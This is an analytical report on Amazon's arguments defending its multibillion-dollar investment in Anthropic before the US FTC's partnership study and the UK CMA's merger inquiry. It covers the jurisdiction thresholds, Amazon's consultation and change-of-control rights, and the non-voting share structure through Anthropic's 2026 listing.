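# Amazon's defense of its Anthropic investment before the FTC and the UK's CMA

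## The investment and the two reviews

Between September 2023 and March 2024, Amazon invested $4 billion in Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude AI models. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, examined the deal as one of three cases in a fact-finding study and published a staff report in January 2025. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews mergers, opened an inquiry into the deal in August 2024 and closed it seven weeks later because the deal fell outside its jurisdiction.

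Amazon argued that UK merger law did not apply to its investment in Anthropic, that it had no influence over the company, and that the deal left Anthropic free to work with others and added a competitor to the AI market. The strength of these arguments depends partly on the deal's terms and partly on what each authority had the power to ask.

### The deal

Amazon's subsidiary Amazon Web Services (AWS) is a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing over the internet. AI developers need a great deal of computing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in April 2024 that the models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and that the figure would move toward $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), the staff report on the American study, includes his estimate. Few start-ups can raise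 that much from ordinary venture investors, but the large cloud providers have both the money and the chips.

Former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021. It is a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a public purpose alongside profit. Its large backers included Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, and the venture capital firms Menlo Ventures and Spark Capital. Anthropic was Amazon's customer and supplier, and also its competitor, because Amazon had its own family of AI models, called Titan.

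The CMA's published decision, *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), gives the fullest official account of the terms. Amazon invested $1.25 billion in September 2023 and $2.75 billion in March 2024 through two convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares under agreed conditions. Amazon's notes could turn only into non-voting shares. The public text does not give the conditions for conversion.

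US law requires companies to notify the FTC and the Justice Department before they complete certain large acquisitions. Amazon's loan took the form of convertible notes, which need no such notification until they convert, as Nylen (2024) explained in *FTC sends subpoenas to Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon amid antitrust concerns*. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, criticized the technology companies for structuring their AI deals to avoid this requirement.

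Three commercial arrangements came with the money:

- **Computing.** AWS would supply Anthropic with compute, the chips and servers used to train and run AI models. This included Trainium and Inferentia, AI chips that Amazon designs itself and that customers can use only through AWS. AWS became Anthropic's primary cloud provider (the CMA's summary adds "for certain workloads"), and the two companies agreed to work together on later generations of the chips.
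- **Distribution.** Anthropic would offer its models on Bedrock, the AWS service through which customers use AI models from several developers. The commitment was long-term and covered future models as well as existing ones.
- **Licensing.** Amazon received a license to use Anthropic's models in its own services. Amazon told the CMA that its developers and engineers would reach the models through Bedrock and use them to improve existing applications and build new products across its businesses.

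The CMA described all of these as non-exclusive, so on paper Anthropic could buy computing from other cloud providers and sell its models elsewhere. It was already selling them through Google Cloud. Amazon also obtained some rights to be consulted on Anthropic's business. According to press reports, Anthropic also promised to buy $4 billion of AWS services over five years, but this commitment does not appear in the CMA's public text. Amazon invested a further $4 billion in November 2024, after the CMA had closed its case.

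### The FTC study

With no merger filing to review, the FTC used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it compel a company to answer written questions about its organization, conduct, management and relations with other companies, whether or not it suspects anyone of breaking the law. On January 25, 2024, the commissioners voted 3–0 to send 6(b) orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and gave each company 45 days to respond. The orders concerned Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic. Staff picked these partnerships because they were, according to public reporting, the largest of their kind.

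The FTC listed five kinds of information that it wanted:

1. the agreements themselves and the strategic reasons for them;
2. their practical effects, including decisions about new products, governance or oversight rights, and the subjects of regular meetings;
3. the companies' own analyses of the competitive impact;
4. competition for the inputs and resources that AI development needs;
5. whatever the companies had told other government bodies, foreign ones included, in related inquiries.

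The full text of the orders required each company to explain the "nature and extent" of its influence over its partner, including any say in pricing, product launches and hiring. Each also had to hand over senior management's documents, going back to January 2022, on any expectation of exclusivity or privileged access. Amazon's defense rests on similar points. The orders also demanded submissions made to foreign authorities, so the FTC could in principle have obtained the arguments Amazon made to the CMA. But the orders went out more than two months before the CMA first wrote to Amazon, and the public record does not show whether the FTC ever received them.

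A 6(b) study produces a report. It cannot block or unwind a deal or impose a penalty, though Nylen noted that the FTC may use what it learns to open an investigation or assist an existing one. On the day the study opened, Slaughter warned that studying a market was no substitute for enforcement.

The five companies supplied information until September 2024, and staff added public material up to January 2025. The FTC released the report on January 17, 2025, after commissioners voted 5–0 to allow it. The report gives the views of FTC staff, not necessarily those of the commissioners. Staff wrote that they had not assessed whether anyone had acted illegally and that the partnerships' effect on competition was beyond the report's scope. They said the FTC would need facts from other companies in the market to judge that effect, and the study had drawn only on the five that received orders.

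Two of the five commissioners thought staff had still gone too far. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected to a chapter on "areas to watch", which he called speculation. In his view, a study this quick and narrow could not support broad conclusions about the AI industry, "or even about the partnerships themselves". Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, shared his concerns but said the report gave a more detailed picture of the partnerships than anyone had previously published. Both commissioners objected to the forecasts but supported publishing the account of what the contracts and internal documents contained, which makes that account the safer part of the report to rely on.

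Even there, it is often unclear which statements apply to Amazon, and a quotation from an unnamed cloud provider is not evidence about the company. To protect trade secrets and confidential business information, staff removed names from most of the company documents. They used phrases such as "one CSP partner" (CSP stands for cloud service provider) or "at least one partnership" and blacked out identifying details. The study covered three partnerships, so a statement about "at least one" may apply only to Microsoft and OpenAI, and a statement about "multiple" partnerships may exclude Amazon's. The summary of key terms refers to "the partnerships" in general, but staff warned in a footnote that a given term may not apply to all of them. Where staff did name Amazon, they generally relied on press releases, earnings calls and newspaper reports.

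Some press coverage blurred this distinction. FTC staff wrote that the partnerships left open the possibility that the cloud providers could fully acquire the AI developers. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft-OpenAI Partnership Raises Antitrust Concerns, FTC Says* (2025) presented this as a risk that the commission itself had attributed to all three deals, including Amazon's. The article condenses the report's summary fairly but omits the footnote. In the body of the report, staff said only that some respondents had recognized an acquisition as a possibility and that others were less receptive to the idea, without identifying which respondents held each view.

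### The CMA inquiry

In a UK merger inquiry under the Enterprise Act 2002, the CMA first asks whether a transaction has created a "relevant merger situation", a legal condition for referring the deal for an in-depth investigation. If it has, the CMA then asks whether the result may be a substantial lessening of competition in the UK. Ticker's *Merger Update* (2024), a repost of the launch announcement, sets out both questions. In phase 1, the CMA decides only whether to send the deal to phase 2, the in-depth investigation, which can end with the CMA prohibiting a merger or ordering the companies to undo it.

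A CMA team that looks for deals worth investigating picked out the Amazon investment. The team asked whether there was a "reasonable chance" that the deal would meet the conditions for a phase 2 referral. That is a modest threshold, and opening the case implied no finding against Amazon.

Most of the exchange took place before the inquiry formally began. The CMA sent Amazon an enquiry letter on April 8, 2024, within weeks of the second payment. Amazon replied on April 18, disclosing the rights it had obtained beyond the commercial terms, and replied again on May 2. The next day it filed a separate submission, stating in the title that the "Minority Investment does not give rise to a relevant merger situation". The CMA also invited comments from interested parties from April 24 to May 9. It sent Anthropic a formal demand for information on May 29, and Anthropic answered in June.

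On August 8 the CMA announced that it had enough information to start phase 1 and set a deadline of October 4 for its decision. It reached the decision a week early, on September 27, and published the full text on October 17. The CMA concluded that no relevant merger situation existed, because the deal met neither of the size tests in the Act.

The case therefore ended before the CMA reached any view on competition. The CMA never made the finding reported in the headline of PYMNTS's *UK’s CMA Decides Amazon-Anthropic Partnership Won’t Lessen Competition in AI*.

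The CMA's decision names Amazon and Anthropic throughout but leaves out, at their request, details such as Anthropic's turnover, the share of its computing that came from AWS and parts of Amazon's consultation rights. The FTC's staff published much of what the companies wrote but withheld which company wrote it. Either document rarely fills a gap in the other with information attributed to Amazon.

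### What Amazon said in public

Amazon declined to comment when the FTC opened its study, Nylen reported on the afternoon of January 25, 2024. That night, Mathews (2024) reported in *The FTC's inquiry into Microsoft, Amazon, and Alphabet's AI alliances* that Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI had all declined to comment. But Rima Alaily, a Microsoft vice president, told Mathews that partnerships between independent companies were "promoting competition and accelerating innovation". A Google spokesperson hoped the study would expose companies with a long history of locking in customers, evidently meaning Google's rivals in cloud computing.

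Amazon was much more forthcoming in Britain. When phase 1 began in August, a spokesperson told CNBC that the company was "disappointed". The spokesperson said the collaboration raised no competition concerns and did not meet the CMA's own threshold for review. Amazon had no board seat or decision-making power at Anthropic, the spokesperson added, and its money was helping Anthropic to widen choice and competition. This statement, which NECN also carried, contained nearly all of Amazon's defense. To support it, Amazon also hired economists from the consultancy Charles River Associates (CRA), who gave the CMA estimates of the companies' shares of supply and an assessment of the deal's competitive effects, according to CRA's *CMA clears Amazon’s partnership with Anthropic after phase 1 review*.

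The difference in procedure probably explains some of this. The CMA could have sent the deal to phase 2, and it had to apply legal thresholds that Amazon could argue the deal did not meet. The FTC's study had no such thresholds and would not end in a ruling. But Microsoft and Google faced the same study and made their case in public, so procedure cannot be the whole explanation. A refusal to comment on the day the orders went out is also little evidence about the merits either way.

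Microsoft defended itself again when the staff report appeared a year later. Verdict quoted Alaily as saying that the partnership with OpenAI had enabled one of the most successful AI start-ups in the world. Amazon's arguments, by contrast, are best documented in the British case, where it framed them for a merger authority applying British law. Much of the evidence needed to test them is in the American report, which covers three partnerships and seldom identifies Amazon's.

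## The argument that UK merger law did not apply

Amazon argued in its submission of May 3, 2024 that its minority investment in Anthropic had created no relevant merger situation, so the CMA had no power to refer the deal for an in-depth investigation. The CMA cited the submission as an example of Amazon's consistent position that it had not acquired material influence over Anthropic. Material influence is the lowest level of control that can count as a merger in UK law. Amazon and Anthropic also told the CMA that their combined share of supply in the UK was below 25%. Either ground would have been enough to deny the CMA jurisdiction.

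Amazon made the point more briefly in public, as in its August statement about the CMA's threshold. RTÉ's *UK probes Amazon partnership with AI firm Anthropic* also carried that statement. When the CMA closed the case in September, Amazon welcomed a decision "acknowledging its lack of jurisdiction", as ABC News' *Amazon's $4 billion partnership with AI startup Anthropic gets UK competition clearance* reported.

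Amazon had outside support. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argued in its May submission, *Comments to the UK Competition and Markets Authority Regarding the Amazon-Anthropic Partnership* (2024), that the deal did not meet the legal criteria and that the CMA should not intervene. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, complained in August of a "novel application of merger control rules" and said that months of uncertainty seriously burdened fast-moving businesses. But a coalition of civil society groups wanted the CMA to go ahead with its review. In ARTICLE 19's *CMA’s invitation to comment on AI partnerships and other arrangements* (2024), it called the deal part of a "next wave of roll-ups" in the AI industry.

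### The legal test

A completed deal has to satisfy three conditions before it counts as a relevant merger situation that the CMA can refer.

The first is that two or more enterprises "cease to be distinct", meaning they come under common ownership or control. Material influence is enough, so the buyer does not need a majority of the votes.

The second concerns size, and a deal can meet it in either of two ways. Under the turnover test, as the *Enterprise Act 2002* stood when the CMA decided the case, the company being taken over had to have UK turnover above £70 million. Only that company's UK sales counted, so Amazon's size and Anthropic's US sales were irrelevant.

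The alternative is the share of supply test. According to the official explanatory notes to the Act, *Commentary on Sections* (2002), a merger meets this test if it creates or increases a share of at least 25% in the supply of a good or service in the UK or a substantial part of it. A merger can do this only if both companies supply the same good or service, or both buy it, since the Act counts purchases as well as sales.

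The figures below are invented. They show how the test would treat four possible pairs of UK shares.

| Service | Amazon's share | Anthropic's share | Combined share | Does the deal meet the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to AI models | 18% | 9% | 27% | Yes, it creates a share above 25% |
| Access to AI models | 16% | 5% | 21% | No, the total is too low |
| Access to AI models | 30% | 1% | 31% | Yes, it enlarges a share already above 25% |
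| Cloud computing | 30% | 0% | 30% | No, it adds nothing to Amazon's share |

The last row shows why Amazon's strength in cloud computing did not settle whether UK merger law applied. Amazon sells computing and Anthropic buys it, so a link between them does not change Amazon's share of cloud sales. The companies overlapped in AI models. Amazon developed Titan and Anthropic developed Claude, and both offered customers access to models.

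The CMA has broad freedom in applying this test. It decides what counts as a separate description of goods or services. It also chooses the measure, which can be value, cost, price, quantity, capacity, number of workers or "some other criterion, of whatever nature". For example, the combined share of 21% in the second row of the table might be a share of revenue. If the companies had 26% of the users, the CMA could count users instead and find the test met.

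The third condition is that the CMA must make its reference within four months of the merger or of receiving notice of the material facts, whichever is later. The second date matters for partnerships like this one, whose terms are largely private. Amazon did not disclose its consultation rights to the CMA until April 18, 2024, weeks after its second payment.

### The decision

The deal failed the second condition because Anthropic's UK turnover in its last financial year was not above £70 million. The CMA did not publish the exact figure, which Anthropic had supplied on May 2, 2024, almost five months before the CMA closed the case. With the turnover test not met, jurisdiction depended on the share of supply test.

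For that test the CMA asked Amazon, Anthropic and third parties for information. It tried various descriptions of what both companies supplied and various ways of measuring their shares, and found none that gave 25%. The public text does not list these descriptions or the shares the CMA calculated, so an outsider cannot tell how close the companies came to 25%. The result is still fairly strong for Amazon, because the CMA was free to choose the description.

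The CMA's decision was also narrow. The CMA agreed with Amazon that the deal did not meet the threshold for review. Because the deal was too small, the CMA did not need to decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic, and it left that question open. It also did not assess harm to competition, so it did not rule on the other claim in Amazon's August statement, that the collaboration raised no competition concerns.

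This is why ABC News's word "cleared" is misleading. It usually suggests that an authority examined a merger's effect on competition and found nothing seriously wrong. The CMA's *Found Not to Qualify Decision* (2024) stated only that, on the information then available to the CMA, the partnership did not qualify for investigation under the merger provisions of the Act. Amazon's phrase, "lack of jurisdiction", was more accurate than the headline.

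CRA, Amazon's economic adviser, described the outcome less accurately than Amazon did. It wrote that the CMA had decided to "clear" the partnership, and that there was no relevant merger situation because the share test "was passed" whichever goods or services the CMA looked at. This contradicts the decision. If the deal had passed the share test, it would have met the size condition, and the CMA would have had to rule on material influence. CRA may have left out a "not", or may have meant that the test went in Amazon's favor.

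Eight weeks later, the CMA reached the same result on Google's stake in Anthropic, but for a different reason. In *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), dated November 19, it concluded that Google had not acquired material influence over Anthropic. Anthropic's UK turnover was again below £70 million. The CMA considered whether the deal might meet the share of supply test because Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude were two of the world's leading models, but this time it left the question open.

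The CMA ruled on influence but not share of supply in Google's case, and did the reverse in Amazon's. The Google decision may help Amazon by analogy on the question of influence, but it is not a finding about Amazon's deal. The comparison also suggests that Amazon's jurisdictional argument owed much to the weakness of its own models. The CMA did not describe Titan as a leading model in its reasoning, and a stronger Amazon model would have made a combined share of 25% easier to reach.

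### Whether the argument would succeed today

The thresholds changed in January 2025. Under *Part 3 Mergers*, the current text of the Act's merger provisions, the turnover test requires UK turnover above £100 million, up from £70 million. The 25% share test now also requires at least one of the companies to have UK turnover above £10 million. Both changes exclude some smaller deals, but the second would not help Amazon, because the buyer's turnover can meet the requirement.

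A third route into jurisdiction is new, and it matters more for this case. Macfarlanes' *Refining the UK competition regime* calls it the "hybrid" test. It has three requirements:

- one of the companies already supplies or buys at least 33% of some good or service in the UK, or a substantial part of it;
- the same company has UK turnover above £350 million;
- the other company has a link to the UK, for example because it does some of its business there or supplies customers there.

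The hybrid test does not require the companies to overlap or the deal to increase the 33% share. In the invented cloud computing example above, the deal failed the old test because Anthropic sold no computing. That would not matter under the hybrid test, and the deal would meet the first requirement if Amazon's share were 35% instead of 30%.

Amazon had worldwide sales of $575 billion in 2023, so its UK turnover must be well above £350 million. Anthropic has customers and staff in the UK, so it meets the requirement for a UK link. The remaining requirement is a 33% share, which can be of any good or service, even one unrelated to AI. Amazon sells many things in Britain, and cloud computing is the obvious candidate. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* that in October 2026 the CMA was still pressing the two companies to make it easier for customers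 to switch provider. This does not prove a 33% share, but it would be surprising if the CMA could not find one, since it can choose both how to describe the good or service and how to measure the share.

Anthropic's UK turnover is also now too high, or very nearly too high, for the turnover argument to hold. Its UK sales are not public. As the closest published figure, City AM's *Anthropic* reported from company accounts that the UK subsidiary's turnover rose from £5 million in 2023 to £29.5 million in 2024. This is probably the wrong number for the test. The subsidiary spent £24 million on staff in 2024 and made a pre-tax profit of £2.6 million, which suggests that its American parent pays it for its employees' work at cost plus about 10%. Sales to British customers could be much higher or lower.

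Sacra's *Anthropic*, drawing on Anthropic's stock market filing, put the company's worldwide revenue at $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $17.0 billion in the first three quarters of 2026. The £100 million threshold is about $126 million at the exchange rate the CMA used in its Google decision. The UK would have to account for only 0.4% of those nine months' revenue to exceed it, and almost certainly does.

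However, the CMA's 2024 decision used revenue from the last financial year, which would be 2025 for a deal reviewed now. Anthropic was much smaller then, with revenue of $787 million in the second quarter, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue passed $11.5bn, up more than 14-fold*. If revenue was no lower in the two later quarters, the total for the year was at least $2.4 billion, and the UK share needed to reach £100 million was at most a little over 5%. About a third of 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to a Chinese news item on Anthropic's IPO filing, Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). UK revenue therefore probably exceeded £100 million in 2025.

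Amazon's size argument would probably fail today under the hybrid test, even if it still held under the turnover test. To deny jurisdiction, Amazon would have to rely on its other argument, that it had no material influence over Anthropic.

The government has also proposed to narrow the law on that point. On January 20, 2026, the Department for Business and Trade announced reforms that would limit the CMA's discretion over both share of supply and material influence (Osborne Clarke, 2026). For share of supply, the government would delete the phrase "some other criterion, of whatever nature" and leave a fixed list of measures, according to Latham & Watkins' *UK government consults on significant legislative changes to merger control regime* (2026). For material influence, it would replace the present open list of factors with a closed one. The government promised legislation "as soon as Parliamentary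 time allows", according to A&O Shearman's *UK antitrust regime set for further reform as government pushes growth agenda*. The Act still contains the phrase "some other criterion".

In its *CGSH response to DBT competition reform consultation*, Cleary Gottlieb accused the CMA of stretching both tests to reach deals with minimal connection to the UK, and said the proposals did not go far enough. In its own response, the CMA said more sweeping changes were unnecessary and could create uncertainty. The Amazon case only partly supports Cleary Gottlieb's complaint. The CMA spent months on a deal that turned out to be outside its powers, but it did not stretch its open-ended criteria to claim jurisdiction. A shorter list of measures would not have changed that result, but a shorter list of factors for material influence could matter much more to Amazon, because it would now have to defend the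 investment on that test.

Such a dispute could arise only over a new transaction, because the four-month limit on the original investment passed long ago. Amazon's $4 billion investment in November 2024 could be one. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that Amazon added $5 billion on April 20, 2026, with up to $20 billion more to follow. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon valued its stake at about $74 billion in a filing that April, made up of $42.2 billion in convertible notes and $32 billion in non-voting preferred stock.

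Further investment by Amazon does not by itself allow the CMA to open a new review. The new transaction must make the two companies cease to be distinct, so the CMA would have to show that the transaction gave Amazon material influence for the first time or raised its existing influence to a higher level of control. The 2024 decision does not prevent this, because the CMA limited its finding to the information it had at the time. In the Google case, it likewise disclaimed jurisdiction over the partnership only "in its current form".

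Amazon's one technical reply would be that if it had already gained material influence in 2024, a later investment that left it with the same degree of influence would not be a new merger. But Amazon would then have to abandon what it told the CMA throughout the first inquiry.

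## The argument that Amazon had no influence over Anthropic

When the CMA invited comments on the investment in late April 2024, Amazon said it was "unprecedented for the CMA to review a collaboration of this type". Cyprus Mail also quoted Amazon as saying that, "unlike partnerships between other AI startups and large technology companies", its own involved a limited investment and gave it no director or observer on Anthropic's board. Amazon meant both points to show that it could not steer Anthropic.

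"Unprecedented" was an overstatement. In the same week, the CMA asked for comments on Microsoft's partnership with Mistral, a French AI developer, and it had been collecting views on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI since December. It had also reviewed Amazon's own minority investment in the food delivery company Deliveroo, in a case begun in 2019. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) cited the Deliveroo case in a submission supporting Amazon, complaining that the CMA had arguably departed from its guidance on influence in that review. Amazon may have meant that no authority had reviewed a deal that gave the investor so little formal power, but whether that is true depends on what Amazon had obtained.

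### The comparison with Microsoft

Amazon did not say which other partnerships it meant, but Microsoft's with OpenAI fits best. By September 2024 Microsoft had committed $13 billion to OpenAI, more than three times what Amazon had invested in Anthropic by then. When Amazon made its statement, Microsoft also had an observer on OpenAI's board. An observer attends board meetings and usually sees the directors' papers, but cannot vote. According to the FTC staff report, one person had earlier sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. Neither authority reported any such board link between Amazon and Anthropic, so the comparison was fair in April 2024.

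Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, while competition authorities were examining the partnership. A spokesperson said that Microsoft would still receive information from OpenAI and that there would be regular meetings with stakeholders. When the CMA opened phase 1 on Amazon's deal in August, Microsoft had no board seat either, but it would be odd to conclude that it had lost its influence over OpenAI. Amazon's lack of a board seat is equally weak evidence that it had no influence over Anthropic.

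### Formal power or real influence

Anthropic supported Amazon's account in August 2024, saying that it was an independent company and that Amazon had no seat on its board, according to PYMNTS's *UK's CMA Launches Merger Inquiry Into Amazon Partnership With Anthropic*. Anthropic's statement is some evidence, since the company knew what its management had to discuss with Amazon. But it had also taken Amazon's money and had its own interest in a quick end to the inquiry.

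CCIA argued that Amazon would be unable to shape Anthropic's commercial strategy because it was taking a minority stake and Anthropic would remain a separate company. It wanted the CMA to keep a "bright line" between true acquisitions of influence and investments that are "simply funding". It listed a majority of the equity, board seats and veto rights as objective signs of influence. CCIA said that if the CMA investigated deals without any of these, no minority investor could be sure of escaping review, and companies would find it harder to raise capital.

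This is a reasonable argument about what the law should be, but it is poor evidence about Amazon. CCIA limited its judgment to the partnership "as announced thus far", and neither company had announced the rights that Amazon obtained beyond the commercial terms. ITIF, the think tank that wrote in Amazon's support, argued that the deal could not be a merger because Amazon had no "corporate control" over Anthropic. But UK law requires only that the investor have material influence, which falls well short of control.

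The civil society groups whose submission Article 19 published took the opposite view, arguing that large technology companies used different formal structures to bring AI start-ups under their control and had designed the deals to avoid scrutiny. Their claim about motive is hard to prove, but they identified a real weakness in CCIA's proposal. Investors choose the form of their deals, so if only board seats, vetoes and majority stakes counted, an investor could avoid a merger review by negotiating other means of influence.

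The CMA already takes a broader approach than CCIA wanted. It asks whether the investor can influence the other company's "policy", meaning how that company manages its business, including its strategic direction and its ability to set and achieve commercial objectives. The CMA looks at the whole relationship, case by case, focusing on "substance rather than legal form". It says commercial arrangements vary too much for it to state categorically what will or will not amount to material influence.

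The CMA's test focuses on the investor's ability to influence policy, so Amazon could not win simply by showing that it had never used a right. The CMA also considers the investor's status and expertise. Anthropic's managers might well take advice from their main cloud provider more seriously than the same advice from a pension fund with an equal stake. The target's identity and corporate policy also count, which could help Amazon because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and does not answer to its investors alone.

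### The rights Amazon disclosed

Amazon told the CMA on April 18, 2024 that it had secured certain rights over Anthropic's business. This was about a week before it told the press that it had no director or observer. The public statement was accurate as far as it went, but Amazon did not mention these rights in it. The CMA's published documents describe three of them:

- Amazon could consult with Anthropic's management and advise it on significant business issues.
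- Amazon could address Anthropic about its concerns regarding such issues.
- Amazon had a "right of first notification" about any potential change of control over Anthropic.

The third right does not appear in the full decision that the CMA published in October, because the CMA deleted the words describing it at the companies' request. UKTN (2024) reported it in September as a right to notification "upon a change of control". The CMA's summary of its decision confirms the right but describes a stronger version, in which Anthropic had to tell Amazon about a *potential* change of control so that Amazon could make a counteroffer within a certain period.

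Under this right, as the summary describes it, Anthropic could hear Amazon's counteroffer and still sell to someone else, so Amazon had no veto. But other bidders might hesitate to spend months preparing an offer if they knew that Amazon would learn of it in time to make a higher one. The right could therefore affect the most important strategic decision that Anthropic could make, which is hard to reconcile with CCIA's description of an investor that only supplies money.

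The two consultation rights are harder to assess because the CMA redacted the subjects they cover, along with something else that Anthropic had agreed to do. A right to consult and advise obliges managers to listen but not to follow the advice, and large minority investors often ask for something similar. How much influence it gives depends largely on the subject. Consultation before Anthropic signed with another cloud provider, for instance, would bear directly on its commercial policy, unlike consultation after a data breach.

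The CMA said that consultation and advice rights like these were "in principle capable of contributing" to a finding of material influence. It took the same view of agreements to supply computing or distribute models, if they make a developer so dependent on a cloud provider that the provider can influence the developer's commercial policy. It had explained this reasoning in its decision on Microsoft and Mistral. The CMA would also have considered the parts of the deal together, so rights that were harmless on their own could have mattered more when combined with Anthropic's reliance on AWS.

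The CMA left open whether Amazon had influence over Anthropic, so it made no finding against Amazon. It did reject the idea that the lack of a board seat could settle the question.

### What FTC staff found

FTC staff found that at least one of the three partnerships allowed the cloud provider's senior executives to consult with or advise the AI developer, and at least one gave the provider advance notice of important decisions. Staff thought such rights might let the cloud providers influence the developers.

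The first finding closely resembles the CMA's description of Amazon's rights, and the staff quite likely had Amazon's deal in mind, among others. The second resembles the change-of-control right, but "important decisions" could cover much more than a sale of the company. Neither match is certain, since the findings are anonymous.

FTC staff also noted that the rights varied in how far the cloud providers had exercised them and in how much they could affect a developer's day-to-day operations. This helps Amazon because a right it never used would be weak evidence that it had changed any of Anthropic's decisions, though the right would still count toward its *ability* to influence Anthropic under the UK test. The FTC published no example of Amazon changing a decision at Anthropic.

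The study also weakens Amazon's point about having no observer, because one of the main benefits of an observer seat is information. Staff found that at least one cloud provider could see its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue trends, with no mention of a board seat. In at least one case the contract required the developer to share financial and performance data. The study doesn't name the companies in these findings either. But in November 2026 Anthropic warned in the final prospectus for its stock market listing that its arrangements with cloud providers, including Amazon, gave them "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms" on the platforms they operate (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*).

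An investor can know a great deal about a company and have no influence over its plans. But that knowledge makes a right to give advice more useful, because the investor knows when to speak up and about what.

### A much larger stake, still without votes

Amazon's description of its investment as "limited" was already debatable in April 2024, when it had just finished investing $4 billion. The investment was much smaller than Microsoft's in OpenAI and gave Amazon no voting rights. A further $4 billion in November 2024 brought Amazon's total to $8 billion by the FTC staff's count, compared with $2.55 billion from Google.

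By October 2026, Amazon's quarterly report listed $18 billion invested in Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). That is four and a half times the amount Amazon had called limited. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, under contracts filed with the listing, Anthropic must meet milestones to unlock further money from Amazon. The milestones appear to concern computing capacity, though Anthropic blacked out the quantities. An investor that releases money only when a company reaches agreed targets has some influence over its plans, even without a vote.

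When Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, Amazon held 14.6% of the company, according to the final prospectus. Lichtenberg calculated that Amazon's 1.94 billion shares were worth about $161 billion at the offer price of $83.

That figure leaves out shares that Amazon could obtain from its convertible notes. Amazon can convert the notes only while its stake is at or below 12%. Rijo summarized this as a 12% cap on Amazon's stake, but the stake already exceeded 12% at the listing. The conversion limit is also not a dependable ceiling, because Amazon could have waived it for the listing, though it chose not to. Full conversion would give Amazon about 3.48 billion shares, or 23.6% of the company, worth about $289 billion at the offer price.

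On voting, Amazon's defense has held up much better. All its shares are Class N stock. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first public version of the prospectus, sets out how the company divides votes from economic rights:

| Class of stock | Main holders | Votes | Share in the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Strategic business partners, including Amazon | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
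| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |

The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial interest in Anthropic. Employees other than the founders get Class E shares, which carry votes on a few matters.

Converting the notes would therefore bring Amazon more money but no more say in electing directors. Amazon also cannot acquire votes by holding on to its shares, because Class N stock generally becomes Class A stock only when the holder sells or transfers it to an unaffiliated third party, who then gets the votes. Even if Amazon's entire holding carried votes, the founders would outvote it with their 50.1%, and the trust would still choose most of the directors. The exception for votes required by law is narrow. Delaware law, which applies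 because Anthropic is incorporated there, usually lets a class of shareholders vote on changes that would damage its rights, but this gives them no say over business strategy.

The structure may not always work as smoothly as intended. In *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, Kahn (2026) expected the listing to put increasing pressure on it. But any such pressure would come from shareholders in general, and Amazon would still have no votes to add to it.

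Anthropic is now less reassuring about its investors than it was in 2024. In its final prospectus, it warned that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and that the resulting conflicts of interest were "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when it opened its study, told Axios that the stakes created "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had worried about. The warning shows that Anthropic sees risks in the relationship that a lack of voting rights does not remove. It does not prove that Amazon has influenced anything, because companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

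In June 2026, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among technology leaders who told senior US officials of security concerns about Anthropic's most advanced models, according to a single unnamed source in The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026). The same week, the government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using two of those models. This is weak evidence that Amazon controlled Anthropic in the legal sense, because any company can complain to the government, and one that could direct Anthropic's policy would have had less need to. Some outlets reported that Jassy was on Anthropic's board, but that conflicts with what both companies said in 2024, and Amazon's shares give it no vote to appoint him.

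## The argument that the deal was non-exclusive and added a competitor

When the CMA closed its case in September 2024, Amazon said its investment in Anthropic was helping to "spur entry and competition in generative AI", ABC News reported. This claim depends on another of Amazon's points, that Anthropic could still work with other cloud providers. A developer that could work only with Amazon would add less competition, because Amazon would control how much computing power it got and where customers could buy its models.

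Neither authority ruled on either point.

### Whether Amazon's money added a competitor

In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), an article based on the company's stock market filing. Investors had to cover the difference. At least one company in the FTC study thought that only a few developers could surpass the best models of the time, and that partnerships with cloud providers were an important way to get enough computing.

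A cloud provider has reasons to invest that venture investors lack. It gains a large customer and a leading model to offer its other customers. Without such backing, the market for leading models might have narrowed to Google and Microsoft-backed OpenAI.

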